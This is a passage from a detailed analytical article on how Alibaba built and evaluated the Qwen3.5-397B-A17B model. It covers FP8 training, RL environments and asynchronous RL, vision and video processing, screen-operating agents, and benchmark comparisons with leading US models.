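Training a model of this size requires storing its parameters, a proposed change to each one and the optimizer's records, so developers spread the work over many graphics processors. They can give each processor different examples, layers, experts or slices of the same matrix.

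The best way to divide the language model across processors does not suit the vision encoder, which is much smaller and whose workload varies with the number and size of the images. If both are divided the same way, some processors sit idle while others finish. Alibaba therefore divided the two parts separately and overlapped their calculations. It reports that training on mixed text, images and video reached nearly 100 per cent of the throughput of training on text alone.

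That percentage is relative to Alibaba's own text-only training. It does not mean the processors were busy nearly 100 per cent of the time. Alibaba gives no figure for tokens per second.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

Alibaba did much of the arithmetic in FP8, a family of formats that store each number in 8 bits instead of the usual 16. This saves the most memory on activations, the intermediate results that must be kept until the parameter changes have been calculated. For a text of 262,144 tokens, storing just one 4,096-number vector per token in each of the 60 layers takes about 129 gigabytes at 16 bits and 64 at 8 bits.

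FP8 rounds numbers more coarsely than BF16, the 16-bit format that Alibaba used alongside it. In E4M3, a common FP8 format, the available numbers between 16 and 32 are 2 apart, so 17.3 becomes 18. In BF16, they are 0.125 apart, so 17.3 becomes 17.25. Rounding errors can build up over a long training run and make it unstable.

Alibaba used FP8 for activations, for routing tokens to experts and for the large matrix multiplications. Its software monitored the run and kept sensitive layers in BF16. Alibaba reports about 50 per cent less activation memory and a speed-up of more than 10 per cent. Halving the bits should give that memory saving if nearly all the activations are in FP8. The speed-up is modest, probably because much of the training time goes on moving data between processors and on steps that stayed at 16 bits.

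No one can confirm any of this from the published weights. According to SemiAnalysis, the main download is in BF16, and Alibaba made the separate FP8 version by quantization.

### Reinforcement learning environments

In RL, an environment is a setting in which a model can act, see the result and get a reward. A coding environment might contain a buggy program, a command line and a set of tests. The model reads the files, edits one, runs the program, sees an error and tries again. At the end, the tests run automatically, and the model gets a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. Verma calls this RL with verifiable rewards, because a program checks the attempt and no second model has to estimate its quality.

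A fixed set of examples cannot replace such a setting. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* explains that a recorded example contains only one course of events, while an agent needs to learn what would have followed from all the other actions it might have taken.

Alibaba credits most of its post-training gains over Qwen3 to expanding "virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive". It says it focused on making them harder and more general, and did not tune the model for particular tests. Harder tasks are useful because many RL methods have the model try each task several times and compare every reward with the average. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 succeed, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Verma calls this "advantage collapse", and it affects more of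 the old tasks as a model improves. Alibaba does not say which RL method it used.

*Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, by Fang, Cai and colleagues, links the range of tools a model can use well to the diversity of its training environments. The researchers work at Alibaba, so the paper helps explain the company's approach but is not independent support for it.

Alibaba's direct evidence is a chart of agent performance as it added environments. The chart shows the model's average rank on five tests: BFCL-V4, VITA-Bench, DeepPlanning, Tool Decathlon and MCP-Mark. Ranks don't show how much scores improved. If two rivals score 40 and 41, a model that improves from 20 to 39 stays in third place, while one that improves from 39 to 42 moves from third to first. Alibaba also did not publish a version of the finished model with the better pretraining but Qwen3's smaller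 set of environments, which would separate the effect of pretraining from that of RL. Its explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot verify how much of the improvement came from RL.

### Where the figure of 15,000 environments comes from

VentureBeat reported in launch week, without giving a source, that Alibaba had used "15,000 distinct" RL environments. The number does not appear in the text of Alibaba's announcement. It may come from one of the announcement's charts, since a commenter on the forum Hacker News wrote on release day that the Qwen team "mention they used 15k environments". Without a statement from Alibaba, the number is best treated as unconfirmed.

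Alibaba's own wording is vaguer and suggests a much larger scale. In the announcement, Alibaba says that its RL system can accommodate "million-scale agent scaffolds and environments", which describes the system's capacity, not what Alibaba used. On the model card, Qwen describes RL "scaled across million-agent environments", which could mean a million environments or a million agents working in fewer environments. Both statements could be consistent with 15,000 distinct environments if Alibaba ran many copies of each.

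Alibaba has also not published a list of the environments. Another commenter on Hacker News repeated a rumour that developers mass-produce them by downloading public software projects, having a model insert bugs, and using the projects' own tests to check the fixes. If so, 15,000 environments would be attainable. The types may resemble those simulated by Qwen-AgentWorld, a later Alibaba model, for which Qwen lists seven: tool calling, search, command lines, software engineering, Android phones, websites and computer operating systems.

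### Generating attempts and updating the model at the same time

In the simplest form of RL, the model generates a batch of attempts, the system scores them, and the trainer updates the model's parameters before the next batch starts. This wastes a lot of time on agent tasks, because a batch takes as long as its slowest attempt. If 15 attempts finish in ten minutes and the sixteenth takes an hour, most of the processors sit idle for fifty minutes.

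Alibaba's system is asynchronous, meaning that it generates attempts and updates the model at the same time, on separate groups of processors. The AI news site The Decoder (2026) describes Alibaba's diagram, in which one group generates attempts, a reward service scores them, and a scheduler with three buffers manages the flow of data to the group that trains the model. The system regularly copies the updated parameters back to the first group. *Nobody Agrees on Attention Anymore* (2026), an analysis on Hugging Face, called the details "sparse" and compared the approach with Slime, a system from the Chinese developer Zhipu.

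Outside researchers have used Slime on Qwen models, and their work shows the method more clearly. *TRACE* (2026) describes training the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with a modified version of Slime. The model generates attempts for the next training step while the trainer works on the current one, and it receives new parameters after every update.

The drawback is stale gradients. A gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters. Suppose version 100 of a model starts a long programming task, and the trainer has reached version 108 by the time the task ends. The gradient from that attempt is meant to improve version 100, but the trainer has to apply it to version 108. RL methods are designed to correct for this by comparing how likely the two versions are to produce the same tokens. Small differences compound over a long sequence. If the new version is 1 per cent more likely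 to produce each of 1,000 tokens, it is about 21,000 times as likely to produce the whole sequence.

Developers can limit how many versions old an attempt may be and how much influence it has. *Stale but Stable* (2026) proposes a limit on each update that adapts to staleness, and tests it with new parameters sent out every step or every eight steps. *MOLT* (2026) reports that training stayed stable for 20,000 updates with lags of two and eight versions. Alibaba says its system "effectively bounds gradient staleness" but does not give the bound.

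It also says the system counters skewed data. Short attempts finish first, so without some correction the trainer would see too many quick tasks. Several other techniques either save time or keep the generating and training copies of the model consistent:

- **Rollout router replay** reuses, during training, the experts that each token went to during generation. This addresses the mismatch that Verma found when quantization changed the choice of experts.
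- **End-to-end FP8** uses 8-bit arithmetic for both generation and training.
- **Speculative decoding** speeds up the generation of attempts, as multi-token prediction does for ordinary users.
- **Multi-turn rollout locking** is a term that Alibaba leaves unexplained. The name suggests that it holds something fixed, perhaps the model version, throughout a long attempt.

Alibaba reports that these changes together made training 3 to 5 times as fast, but it does not name the system it compared against. Overlapping generation and updating can at most double the speed, and only when the two stages take equally long. If generation takes 60 minutes and updating takes 30, overlapping them cuts a step from 90 minutes to 60. The rest of the reported speedup would have to come from filling idle processors and from faster generation.

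Alibaba's range is believable, though this evidence comes from a different system. *AsyncOPD* (2026) reports up to 3.8 times the throughput of a strictly turn-taking system, with about the same final accuracy. Its models had only 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and were trained by on-policy distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's judgement of its output.

### The technical report that has not appeared

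In February, Alibaba promised that an "upcoming technical report" would give RL results on a wider range of tasks, but no such report on the main model had appeared by early December 2026. Researchers still cite the launch announcement instead. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), from November, cites it for Qwen3.5 but cites full papers for GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) also lists the announcement as the official source. By contrast, Alibaba published a technical report on Qwen3 in 2025.

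The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, which the Qwen team released in April 2026, covers a different model. Qwen3.5-Omni also understands sound and produces speech, and Alibaba offers it only through an API. Its training data included more than 100 million hours of audio-visual material, but this does not indicate what data the 397B model was trained on. The two models share some parts, including Qwen3.5's vision encoder, which the team identifies as SigLIP2, a type of image encoder from Google.

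For the main model, Alibaba has not disclosed:

- the sources of the training data, the exact number of tokens or the proportions of text, images and video
- how much of the data came from other AI models
- the amount of computation, the cost or the length of the training run
- the type and number of processors, although one Hacker News commenter asked on release day whether they were Chinese
- the RL method, the number of updates or the list of environments

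### What outsiders can check

The weights settle questions about what the model is and what it can do. They say much less about how Alibaba made it.

| Claim | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| Layers, experts and active parameters | Yes, from the weights and configuration file |
| Scores of the finished model | Mostly, by repeating the tests, though results depend on the harness |
| Scores of the base model | No, because the download contains only the post-trained model |
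| Parity with Qwen3-Max's base model | No, because Alibaba has published neither base model |
| Amount and filtering of the data | No |
| Share of the gains due to RL | No, because that requires the model from before RL |
| Memory and speed gains in training | No, because they depend on Alibaba's software and processors |

NVIDIA's guide to RL with Qwen3.5 lists base versions of two smaller models, the 9B and 35B-A3B, so researchers can do a partial check by comparing those with the finished versions.

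Outsiders can also continue the training. Mercor (2026), which supplies training data to AI developers, reports that RL on fewer than 1,000 expert-labelled tasks nearly doubled another open model's score on APEX-Agents, a test of office work. Mercor later applied the method to a model with 397 billion parameters, almost certainly this one, and published the training script, the resulting weights and the test records. Alibaba has released no equivalent material for its own RL.

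## How well does it understand images and long video and operate screens?

In Alibaba's tests, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B does about as well on images as the leading closed models of early 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It is strongest at mathematics with diagrams and at reading documents, and its video results are more mixed. It comes close to Claude Opus 4.5 at operating a computer, though later Qwen models score far higher than either.

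### From pixels to tokens

The software first cuts a picture into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, each containing 768 numbers (three colour values per pixel). The vision encoder processes all the squares together and produces a vector for each one, so the vector for part of a wheel can reflect the car around it. A small network, the merger, then combines each 2 × 2 block of squares into one visual token of 4,096 numbers, the same length as a text token's vector. These dimensions come from a configuration file on Hugging Face for a smaller Qwen3.5 model, whose encoder has 27 layers.

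One visual token therefore covers 32 × 32 pixels. Alibaba Cloud's *Image and video understanding* gives the same figure for the whole Qwen3.5 series, with this formula:

image tokens = h × w / (32 × 32) + 2

Here h and w are the image's height and width in pixels, rounded to multiples of 32, and the 2 is for the markers at the start and end of the image. A 1920 × 1080 screenshot takes 60 × 34 + 2 = 2,042 tokens, because its height rounds to 1,088. The largest images that the service accepts without shrinking them take about 16,384 tokens, a sixteenth of the open model's context window.

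The model inserts the visual tokens into the text where the picture appears. It marks each token's position by extending the rotary position embeddings it uses for word order. Of the 32 pairs of numbers that rotate in each query and key, 11 encode time, 11 height and 10 width. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that the team interleaves the three kinds because an older layout, with a separate block for each, worked less well on long videos.

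### What early fusion means

Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 by early fusion, which means training one model on text and visual tokens together. For Qwen3-VL, it instead attached a SigLIP2 vision encoder to a finished Qwen3 text model. It trained only the merger, the part that connects the two, for the first 67 billion tokens. It then trained all the parts together on about 2.1 trillion more tokens, in sequences of up to 262,144 tokens.

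Attaching vision takes less compute because a developer can reuse an existing text model. But that model's representations are already suited to text, and further training on images can damage its language skills. The Qwen3-VL team mixed in text-only data to prevent this. Early fusion lets a model learn to represent words and pictures at the same time, but it requires processing images throughout a much longer training run.

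Researchers use "early fusion" in different ways. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reserves it for a single transformer that treats every kind of input as equivalent tokens. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) applies it to models with a separately trained encoder, and uses "native fusion" for training everything from scratch. Qwen3.5 combines features of both approaches, since it keeps a separate encoder but Alibaba trained its language model on images from the start. It differs from Qwen3-VL more in how Alibaba trained it than in how its parts connect.

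Qwen3.5 drops DeepStack, a technique Qwen3-VL used to add features from three levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. Qwen3.5 uses only the encoder's final output. This is surprising because the Qwen team had found that DeepStack raised a smaller model's average on 11 tests from 74.7 to 76.0. In its launch announcement, Alibaba gave no reason for the change.

### Does early fusion explain the gains over Qwen3-VL?

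Qwen lists 44 image, video and screen scores for both Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, and Qwen3.5 is ahead on all of them. On MathVision, a set of competition problems with diagrams, it scored 88.6 to Qwen3-VL's 74.6. Alibaba Cloud attributes the improvement to early fusion and to more visual, scientific and video data, and says the models are of "similar scales".

Comparing Qwen3.5 with Qwen3-VL cannot show how much early fusion helped, because Alibaba also changed the attention layers and greatly expanded RL. Qwen3.5 also has 69 per cent more total parameters, though fewer active ones. To isolate early fusion, Alibaba would have to train two models of the same size on the same data, one with images from the start and one with images added later, and then give both the same RL. It has published no such experiment.

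The choice of baseline also flatters Qwen3.5 on some tests. Qwen3-VL came as separate "thinking" and "instruct" models, and only the thinking version reasons before answering. Alibaba mostly used the thinking version's scores, but the instruct version did better on several tests:

| Test | Qwen3-VL thinking | Qwen3-VL instruct | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LVBench (long videos) | 63.6 | 67.7 | 75.5 |
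| ODinW-13 (finding objects in photographs) | 43.2 | 48.6 | 47.0 |
| SUN RGB-D (locating objects in three dimensions) | 34.9 | 39.4 | 38.3 |
| Hypersim (the same, in computer-generated rooms) | 11.0 | 13.0 | 12.5 |

On the last three tests, the older instruct model beats Qwen3.5. On LVBench, Qwen3.5 still leads by 7.8 points.

Alibaba's figures for Qwen3-VL also differ on two medical-image question sets. The model card gives it 72.5 on SLAKE and 56.1 on PMC-VQA, while the launch announcement gives it 54.7 and 41.2. Both list Qwen3.5 at 79.9 on SLAKE and 64.2 on PMC-VQA, so its lead on SLAKE is either 7 points or 25. The Qwen3-VL report does not include either test, and Alibaba has not explained the difference.

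An outside comparison comes closer to matching the models by size. Bazi, Al Rahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing with Structured and Native Multimodal Qwen*, gave small models from both families pairs of aerial images of the same place at different times. The models had to answer questions such as whether the built-up area had grown. The researchers fine-tuned every model on the same examples and left the vision encoders unchanged. These are the percentages of correct answers on the second of two test sets:

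| Approximate size | Qwen3-VL | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 65.38 | 70.94 |
| 4 billion | 69.33 | 69.71 |
| 8 or 9 billion | 68.29 | 69.44 |

Bazi and colleagues conclude that native multimodal models suit this task better. Qwen3.5 scored higher at every size, but only the gap between the 2-billion-parameter models is large. On the other test set, Qwen3.5 led by less than one point at each size. The small models also differ in their training data and attention layers, so these results are only weak evidence that early fusion helps.

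### Image scores by type

The table compares Qwen3.5 with the closed models on some of the image tests that Qwen reports. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Type | Test | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MathVision | 83.0 | 74.3 | 86.6 | 88.6 |
| Mathematics | MathVista | 83.1 | 80.0 | 87.9 | 90.3 |
| University subjects | MMMU | 86.7 | 80.7 | 87.2 | 85.0 |
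| Documents | OmniDocBench 1.5 (converting pages to text) | 85.7 | 87.7 | 88.5 | 90.8 |
| Documents | OCRBench (reading text in images) | 80.7 | 85.8 | 90.4 | 93.1 |
| Documents | CharXiv (reasoning about charts) | 82.1 | 68.5 | 81.4 | 80.8 |
| Spatial | EmbSpatialBench (where objects are) | 81.3 | 75.7 | 61.2 | 84.5 |
| Spatial | ERQA (reasoning for robots) | 59.8 | 46.8 | 70.5 | 67.5 |
| Spatial | LingoQA (driving scenes) | 68.8 | 78.8 | 72.8 | 81.6 |
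| General | RealWorldQA (everyday photographs) | 83.3 | 77.0 | 83.3 | 83.9 |
| General | SimpleVQA (facts about what is shown) | 55.8 | 65.7 | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| Medicine | MedXpertQA-MM | 73.3 | 63.6 | 76.0 | 70.0 |

Qwen3.5 tends to lead when the picture contains everything needed for the answer, as in a geometry problem or a scanned page, but to trail when the question also requires outside knowledge. It trails on SimpleVQA, MMMU and MedXpertQA-MM, though it leads on PMC-VQA, another medical benchmark.

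Qwen3.5's lead on MathVision is fairly convincing because the comparison favored its rivals. Alibaba gave Qwen3.5 one fixed prompt but tried two on each rival and reported the better result. Other leads are too small to mean much. On ZEROBench, a set of 100 very hard visual puzzles, Qwen3.5 solved 12 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 10. Alibaba does not say which of the rivals' scores it measured and which it took from their developers.

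### What a code interpreter adds

Alibaba let Qwen3.5 use a code interpreter on two tests, which lets the model crop and enlarge part of an image, measure colours or count pixels, and then look at the result. In an Alibaba demonstration that The Decoder describes, the model wrote a Python program to find the shortest route through a maze instead of tracing it visually.

| Test | Without code | With code | Best closed model |
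|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision (basic visual skills) | 43.3 | 52.3 | 49.7 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| V* (small details in large photographs) | 91.1 | 95.8 | 88.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) |

On BabyVision, Qwen3.5 beats Gemini 3 Pro with the interpreter but trails by 6.4 points without it. Alibaba does not say whether the rival models had similar tools, so the score without the interpreter is safer to compare. On V*, Qwen3.5 leads with or without it.

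The Qwen3-VL team had already found that tools added about 5 points on V*, more than a larger model did. Qwen3-VL's instruct version reached 93.7 with tools, so Qwen3.5's advance over it on this test is about 2 points, not the 10 that the results table suggests. People who run the downloaded weights need to supply their own code interpreter to get the gain from tools.

### Two hours of video

Alibaba advertises that Qwen3.5 can analyse and summarize videos of up to two hours. Alibaba Cloud's *Visual understanding models* (2026) lists the same limit for Qwen3.5-Plus and a one-hour limit for the hosted Qwen3-VL. Software extracts still frames from each video, by default two per second, and turns them into tokens for the model.

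Two hours is 7,200 seconds, so at the default rate there are 14,400 frames. Dividing the context window among them gives

262,144 / 14,400 ≈ 18 tokens per frame for the open model

1,000,000 / 14,400 ≈ 69 tokens per frame for Qwen3.5-Plus

A single full-HD image takes more than 2,000 tokens. For video, the encoder halves the tokens needed per frame by processing frames in pairs, with each visual token covering the same 32 × 32 pixels in two successive frames. Even so, the open model has only about 36 tokens for each pair, enough for a picture of roughly 256 × 144 pixels. At that size, faces in a crowd blur together and most text on a slide is illegible.

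The allowance is smaller in practice, because the context window must also hold the question, the reasoning and the answer. Qwen advises setting aside 224k tokens for long videos. Qwen3-VL places a written timestamp before each pair of frames. If Qwen3.5 does the same and each timestamp takes five tokens, 7,200 timestamps would use another 36,000 tokens.

Users therefore have to accept smaller pictures, fewer frames or both. For its video tests, the Qwen3-VL team used at most 2,048 frames and 224K tokens. Applied to a two-hour video, the same limits would give sharper pictures at much longer intervals:

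| Setting for a two-hour video | Time between frames | Tokens per pair of frames | Approximate picture size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole 262,144-token window, 2 frames a second | 0.5 seconds | 36 | 256 × 144 |
| Whole million-token window, 2 frames a second | 0.5 seconds | 139 | 500 × 280 |
| 224K tokens, 2,048 frames | 3.5 seconds | 224 | 640 × 360 |

With 3.5 seconds between frames, the model can follow the plot of a film but may miss a goal in a football match or someone pocketing an item. When a video has too many frames, Alibaba Cloud's service drops some at even intervals, regardless of what they show. Users can also extract frames and send them as a list, but the limit of 8,000 images allows only 1.1 frames per second for a two-hour video. For a short event, taking just the relevant clip and sampling it more often would work better.

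The model also cannot process a video's audio track, according to Alibaba Cloud's documentation for its visual models. From a recorded lecture, it receives only the slides and the speaker's gestures unless the user supplies a transcript.

The two-hour claim is correct in that the model can take in a coarse, silent version of a two-hour video. Some evidence shows that a Qwen model can find things in one. The Qwen3-VL team sampled long videos at one frame per second, inserted a conspicuous frame at different points, and asked a question about it. Accuracy was 100 per cent for videos of up to 30 minutes and 99.5 per cent at about two hours, when the input reached a million tokens.

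However, finding one frame that stands out is much easier than following events across a whole film. Qwen3-VL also uses full attention in every layer, unlike Qwen3.5. The later Qwen model that shared Qwen3.5's mix of layers was much worse at recalling text beyond 256,000 tokens, so Qwen3.5 may also struggle with very long videos.

### Scores on video tests

Video-MME covers videos of many kinds, with or without subtitles. MLVU and LVBench concentrate on long ones.

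| Test | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-VL | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME, no subtitles | 85.8 | 81.4 | 87.7 | 79.0 | 83.7 |
| Video-MME, with subtitles | 86.0 | 77.6 | 88.4 | 83.8 | 87.5 |
| MLVU | 85.6 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 83.8 | 86.7 |
| LVBench | 73.7 | 57.3 | 76.2 | 63.6 | 75.5 |
| MMVU (expert subjects) | 80.8 | 77.3 | 77.5 | 71.1 | 75.4 |

Qwen3.5 has the highest score on MLVU and is within a point of Gemini 3 Pro on LVBench, but it scores lowest of the four newer models on MMVU, where questions require specialist knowledge. Subtitles raise its Video-MME score by 3.8 points, which makes sense because the model cannot process audio.

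The comparison with closed models may be unfair to them. In the Qwen3-VL tests, the team gave its own model up to 2,048 frames per video, but limits on resources and on the rivals' interfaces meant it could give only 512 frames to Gemini 2.5 Pro, 256 to GPT-5 and 100 to Claude Opus 4.1. The team acknowledged that this might not be fair. With 100 frames, a model gets one frame for every 36 seconds of an hour-long video. Alibaba gives no frame counts for the Qwen3.5 tests, so similar limits could explain part of Claude's low score on LVBench.

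People who run the open model may need to change a setting to match Alibaba's scores. Qwen's default configuration limits the size of videos to save computation, and the model card recommends raising the limit for hour-long videos.

### How a visual agent works

A visual agent reads a computer or phone screen and acts by clicking, typing and swiping. It needs no special connection to the programs it uses, so it can work with old software that has no interface for other programs. Suppose a user asks an agent to add up the expenses in column B of an open spreadsheet, put the total in cell B13 and save the file:

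1. The harness, the software around the model, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the instruction.
2. The model locates cell B13 and outputs a click at (180, 420). Qwen3-VL gives positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000. If Qwen3.5 does the same, the harness converts this to pixel (346, 454) on a 1920 × 1080 screen.
3. The harness clicks there and takes a new screenshot, in which B13 is selected.
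4. The model outputs the formula "=SUM(B2:B12)" and the Enter key. The next screenshot shows the total.
5. The model outputs the keyboard shortcut for saving. A dialog box appears in the next screenshot, asking whether to keep the file's current format, and the model clicks "Keep".
6. The next screenshot shows that the dialog box has gone, and the model reports that it has finished.

The agent needs a new screenshot after each action because something unexpected, such as a dialog box, may appear. Screenshots also let it detect mistakes, such as a click that landed one row too low. Uncorrected errors add up over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and never corrects an error, would complete a 15-step task only 46 per cent of the time.

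The screenshots also take up much of the context window. One hundred full-HD screenshots take about 204,000 tokens, more than three-quarters of the open model's window, before counting the model's reasoning. For long tasks, a harness can save space by deleting old screenshots or shrinking them.

### Scores for operating screens

OSWorld tests whether an agent can complete tasks on a real desktop system. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes the procedure. Each task starts from a saved state of a virtual computer, usually running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The agent uses the mouse and keyboard until it finishes or reaches a step limit, and then a script checks the machine's state. For the spreadsheet task, the script could open the saved file and read cell B13. Some tasks are impossible, and the agent has to recognize this. OSWorld-Verified is a revised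 version of the test.

AndroidWorld sets similar tasks on an Android phone. ScreenSpot Pro tests only whether a model can use a written description to find the right button or field in a screenshot of professional software.

| Test | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-VL | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 38.2 | 66.3 | not given | 38.1 | 62.2 |
| AndroidWorld | not given | not given | not given | 63.7 | 66.8 |
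| ScreenSpot Pro | not given | 45.7 | 72.7 | 62.0 | 65.6 |

Qwen3.5 scores 24 points higher than Qwen3-VL on OSWorld-Verified but less than 4 points higher on ScreenSpot Pro. Its improvement on desktop tasks therefore probably came more from better decisions over many steps than from sharper vision, which suggests that RL contributed at least as much as early fusion. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on OSWorld-Verified despite scoring 20 points below Qwen3.5 on ScreenSpot Pro, which also suggests that locating buttons is not the main difficulty. Qwen3.5 improved less on phone tasks, gaining only 3 points on AndroidWorld.

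Alibaba does not give the step limit or screen resolution for these tests, and both can affect the results. It also gives no score for Windows or macOS. Outside researchers have begun testing the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on those systems. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) fine-tuned that model on practice tasks made with image generators, then compared it with the original on 361 OSWorld tasks, 154 Windows tasks and 231 macOS tasks. Neither scores for the 35B model nor the aerial-image results of Bazi and colleagues can substitute for tests of the 397B model. The main evidence of the larger model's skill with video and screens still comes from Alibaba.

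Scores on OSWorld-Verified rose quickly after February. In July, the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gave a score of 79.5 per cent for an agent that can type commands as well as click, and can carry out several actions between screenshots. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher in that comparison. In August, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported 86.2 per cent for an agent that sees only screenshots and uses only the mouse and keyboard, with a limit of 100 steps. Qwen3.5 scored about 62 per cent, though the scores may not be comparable.

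OSWorld-Verified has become less useful for comparing the best agents because there is so little room left for improvement. The Qwen-UI-Agent team also used OSWorld-v2, which has longer tasks and separate scores for how often an agent finishes the whole task and how far it gets.

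## How does it compare with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro?

Qwen3.5-397B-A17B beat its leading US rivals on several benchmarks, as Alibaba claimed at launch, but it trailed at least two of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on most of the text tests that Alibaba published. In a table of 40 such tests, it beat all three on 5 and came last of the four on 11. The testing firm Artificial Analysis also placed it slightly behind all three in February 2026. Newer models, including a much smaller one from Alibaba, have since overtaken it by a wide margin.

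### Alibaba's own results

Alibaba Cloud arranged the 40 tests in nine groups. This is where Qwen3.5 finished among the four models in each group:

| Group | Tests | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Following instructions | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Long texts | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Science and expert questions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mathematics and contest programming | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
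| General agent tasks | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Web search | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Languages | 8 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Coding | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 40 | 5 | 6 | 18 | 11 |

Qwen3.5 scored higher than GPT-5.2 on 15 tests, than Opus 4.5 on 13 and than Gemini 3 Pro on 17. It beat Gemini on 12 of the 15 tests of agent tasks, search and coding, but on only 1 of the 14 tests of knowledge, long texts, science and mathematics.

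These are the five tests on which Qwen3.5 beat all three rivals:

| Test | Task | Qwen3.5 | Best US rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | Follow unusual, precise instructions | 76.5 | 75.4 (GPT-5.2) | 1.1 |
| MultiChallenge | Keep track of a long conversation | 67.6 | 64.2 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 3.4 |
| HLE with tools | Answer expert questions with the help of tools | 48.3 | 45.8 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 2.5 |
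| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 69.0 | 67.8 (Opus 4.5) | 1.2 |
| NOVA-63 | Answer exam questions in several languages | 59.1 | 56.7 (Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) | 2.4 |

Qwen3.5's leads are small, and two of them depend on the tools and software used with the model. Its clearest lead is on MultiChallenge, where it was 3.4 points ahead without them. It came third on IFEval, an older and easier test of following instructions.

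### Expert questions and mathematics

Qwen3.5 did worst on hard questions that a model has to answer using only its own knowledge and reasoning. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a collection of very difficult questions written by specialists in many subjects, and HLE-Verified is a version with corrected questions. LiveCodeBench has problems from programming contests, and the last four tests in this table have problems taken from or modelled on mathematics competitions. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is the reasoning version of Alibaba's larger, closed model.

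| Test | GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 35.5 | 30.8 | 37.5 | 30.2 | 28.7 |
| HLE-Verified | 43.3 | 38.8 | 48.0 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 87.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 85.9 | 83.6 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 86.3 | 84.0 | 83.3 | 83.9 | 80.9 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 100 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 94.7 | 92.7 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 99.4 | 92.9 | 97.3 | 98.0 | 94.8 |
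| AIME 2026 | 96.7 | 93.3 | 90.6 | 93.3 | 91.3 |

Several of these gaps mean little. Qwen3.5's 0.7-point lead over Gemini on AIME is smaller than the value of one problem, which is 3.3 points because the exam has 30 problems a year. GPT-5.2 solved everything on the November HMMT, so that test is too easy to show differences between strong models. The gaps on HLE are more informative. Gemini led Qwen3.5 by 8.8 points on the original questions and by 10.4 on the corrected ones, so faulty questions do not explain the difference.

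Qwen3.5 also scored 2.0 to 3.2 points lower than Alibaba's older Qwen3-Max-Thinking on all five tests of mathematics and contest programming, but it scored higher on all six general agent tests, by as much as 19.5 points. The pattern fits Alibaba's emphasis on reinforcement learning in varied environments. It also fits the difference in size, because the much larger Qwen3-Max can store more facts and methods.

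Qwen3.5's results on two tests of long texts were mixed. On AA-LCR, which requires reasoning across long documents, it scored 68.7, between 2 and 5.3 points below the US models. On LongBench v2, it scored 63.2, well above GPT-5.2's 54.5 but below Gemini's 68.2. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the same score on AA-LCR and a lower one on LongBench v2. These results show no sign that Qwen3.5's smaller share of full attention hurt its performance much, although neither test isolates the effect.

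### Coding and tool use

Alibaba sold Qwen3.5 as a basis for agents, so its scores on practical tasks matter more to its intended users than its scores in mathematics. It did not lead the US models on any of these ten tests, but it was usually close to at least one of them:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair faults in real Python projects | 80.0 | 80.9 | 76.2 | 76.4 |
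| SWE-bench Multilingual | The same in other programming languages | 72.0 | 77.5 | 65.0 | 69.3 |
| SecCodeBench | Write secure code | 68.7 | 68.6 | 62.4 | 68.3 |
| Terminal Bench 2 | Complete jobs from a command line | 54.0 | 59.3 | 54.2 | 52.5 |
| TAU2-Bench | Serve customers within a company's rules | 87.1 | 91.6 | 85.4 | 86.7 |
| BFCL-V4 | Call the right functions with the right inputs | 63.1 | 77.5 | 72.5 | 72.9 |
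| VITA-Bench | Arrange everyday services such as deliveries | 38.2 | 56.3 | 51.6 | 49.7 |
| DeepPlanning | Make plans that satisfy many constraints | 44.6 | 33.9 | 23.3 | 34.3 |
| Tool Decathlon | Finish long tasks across many applications | 43.8 | 43.5 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
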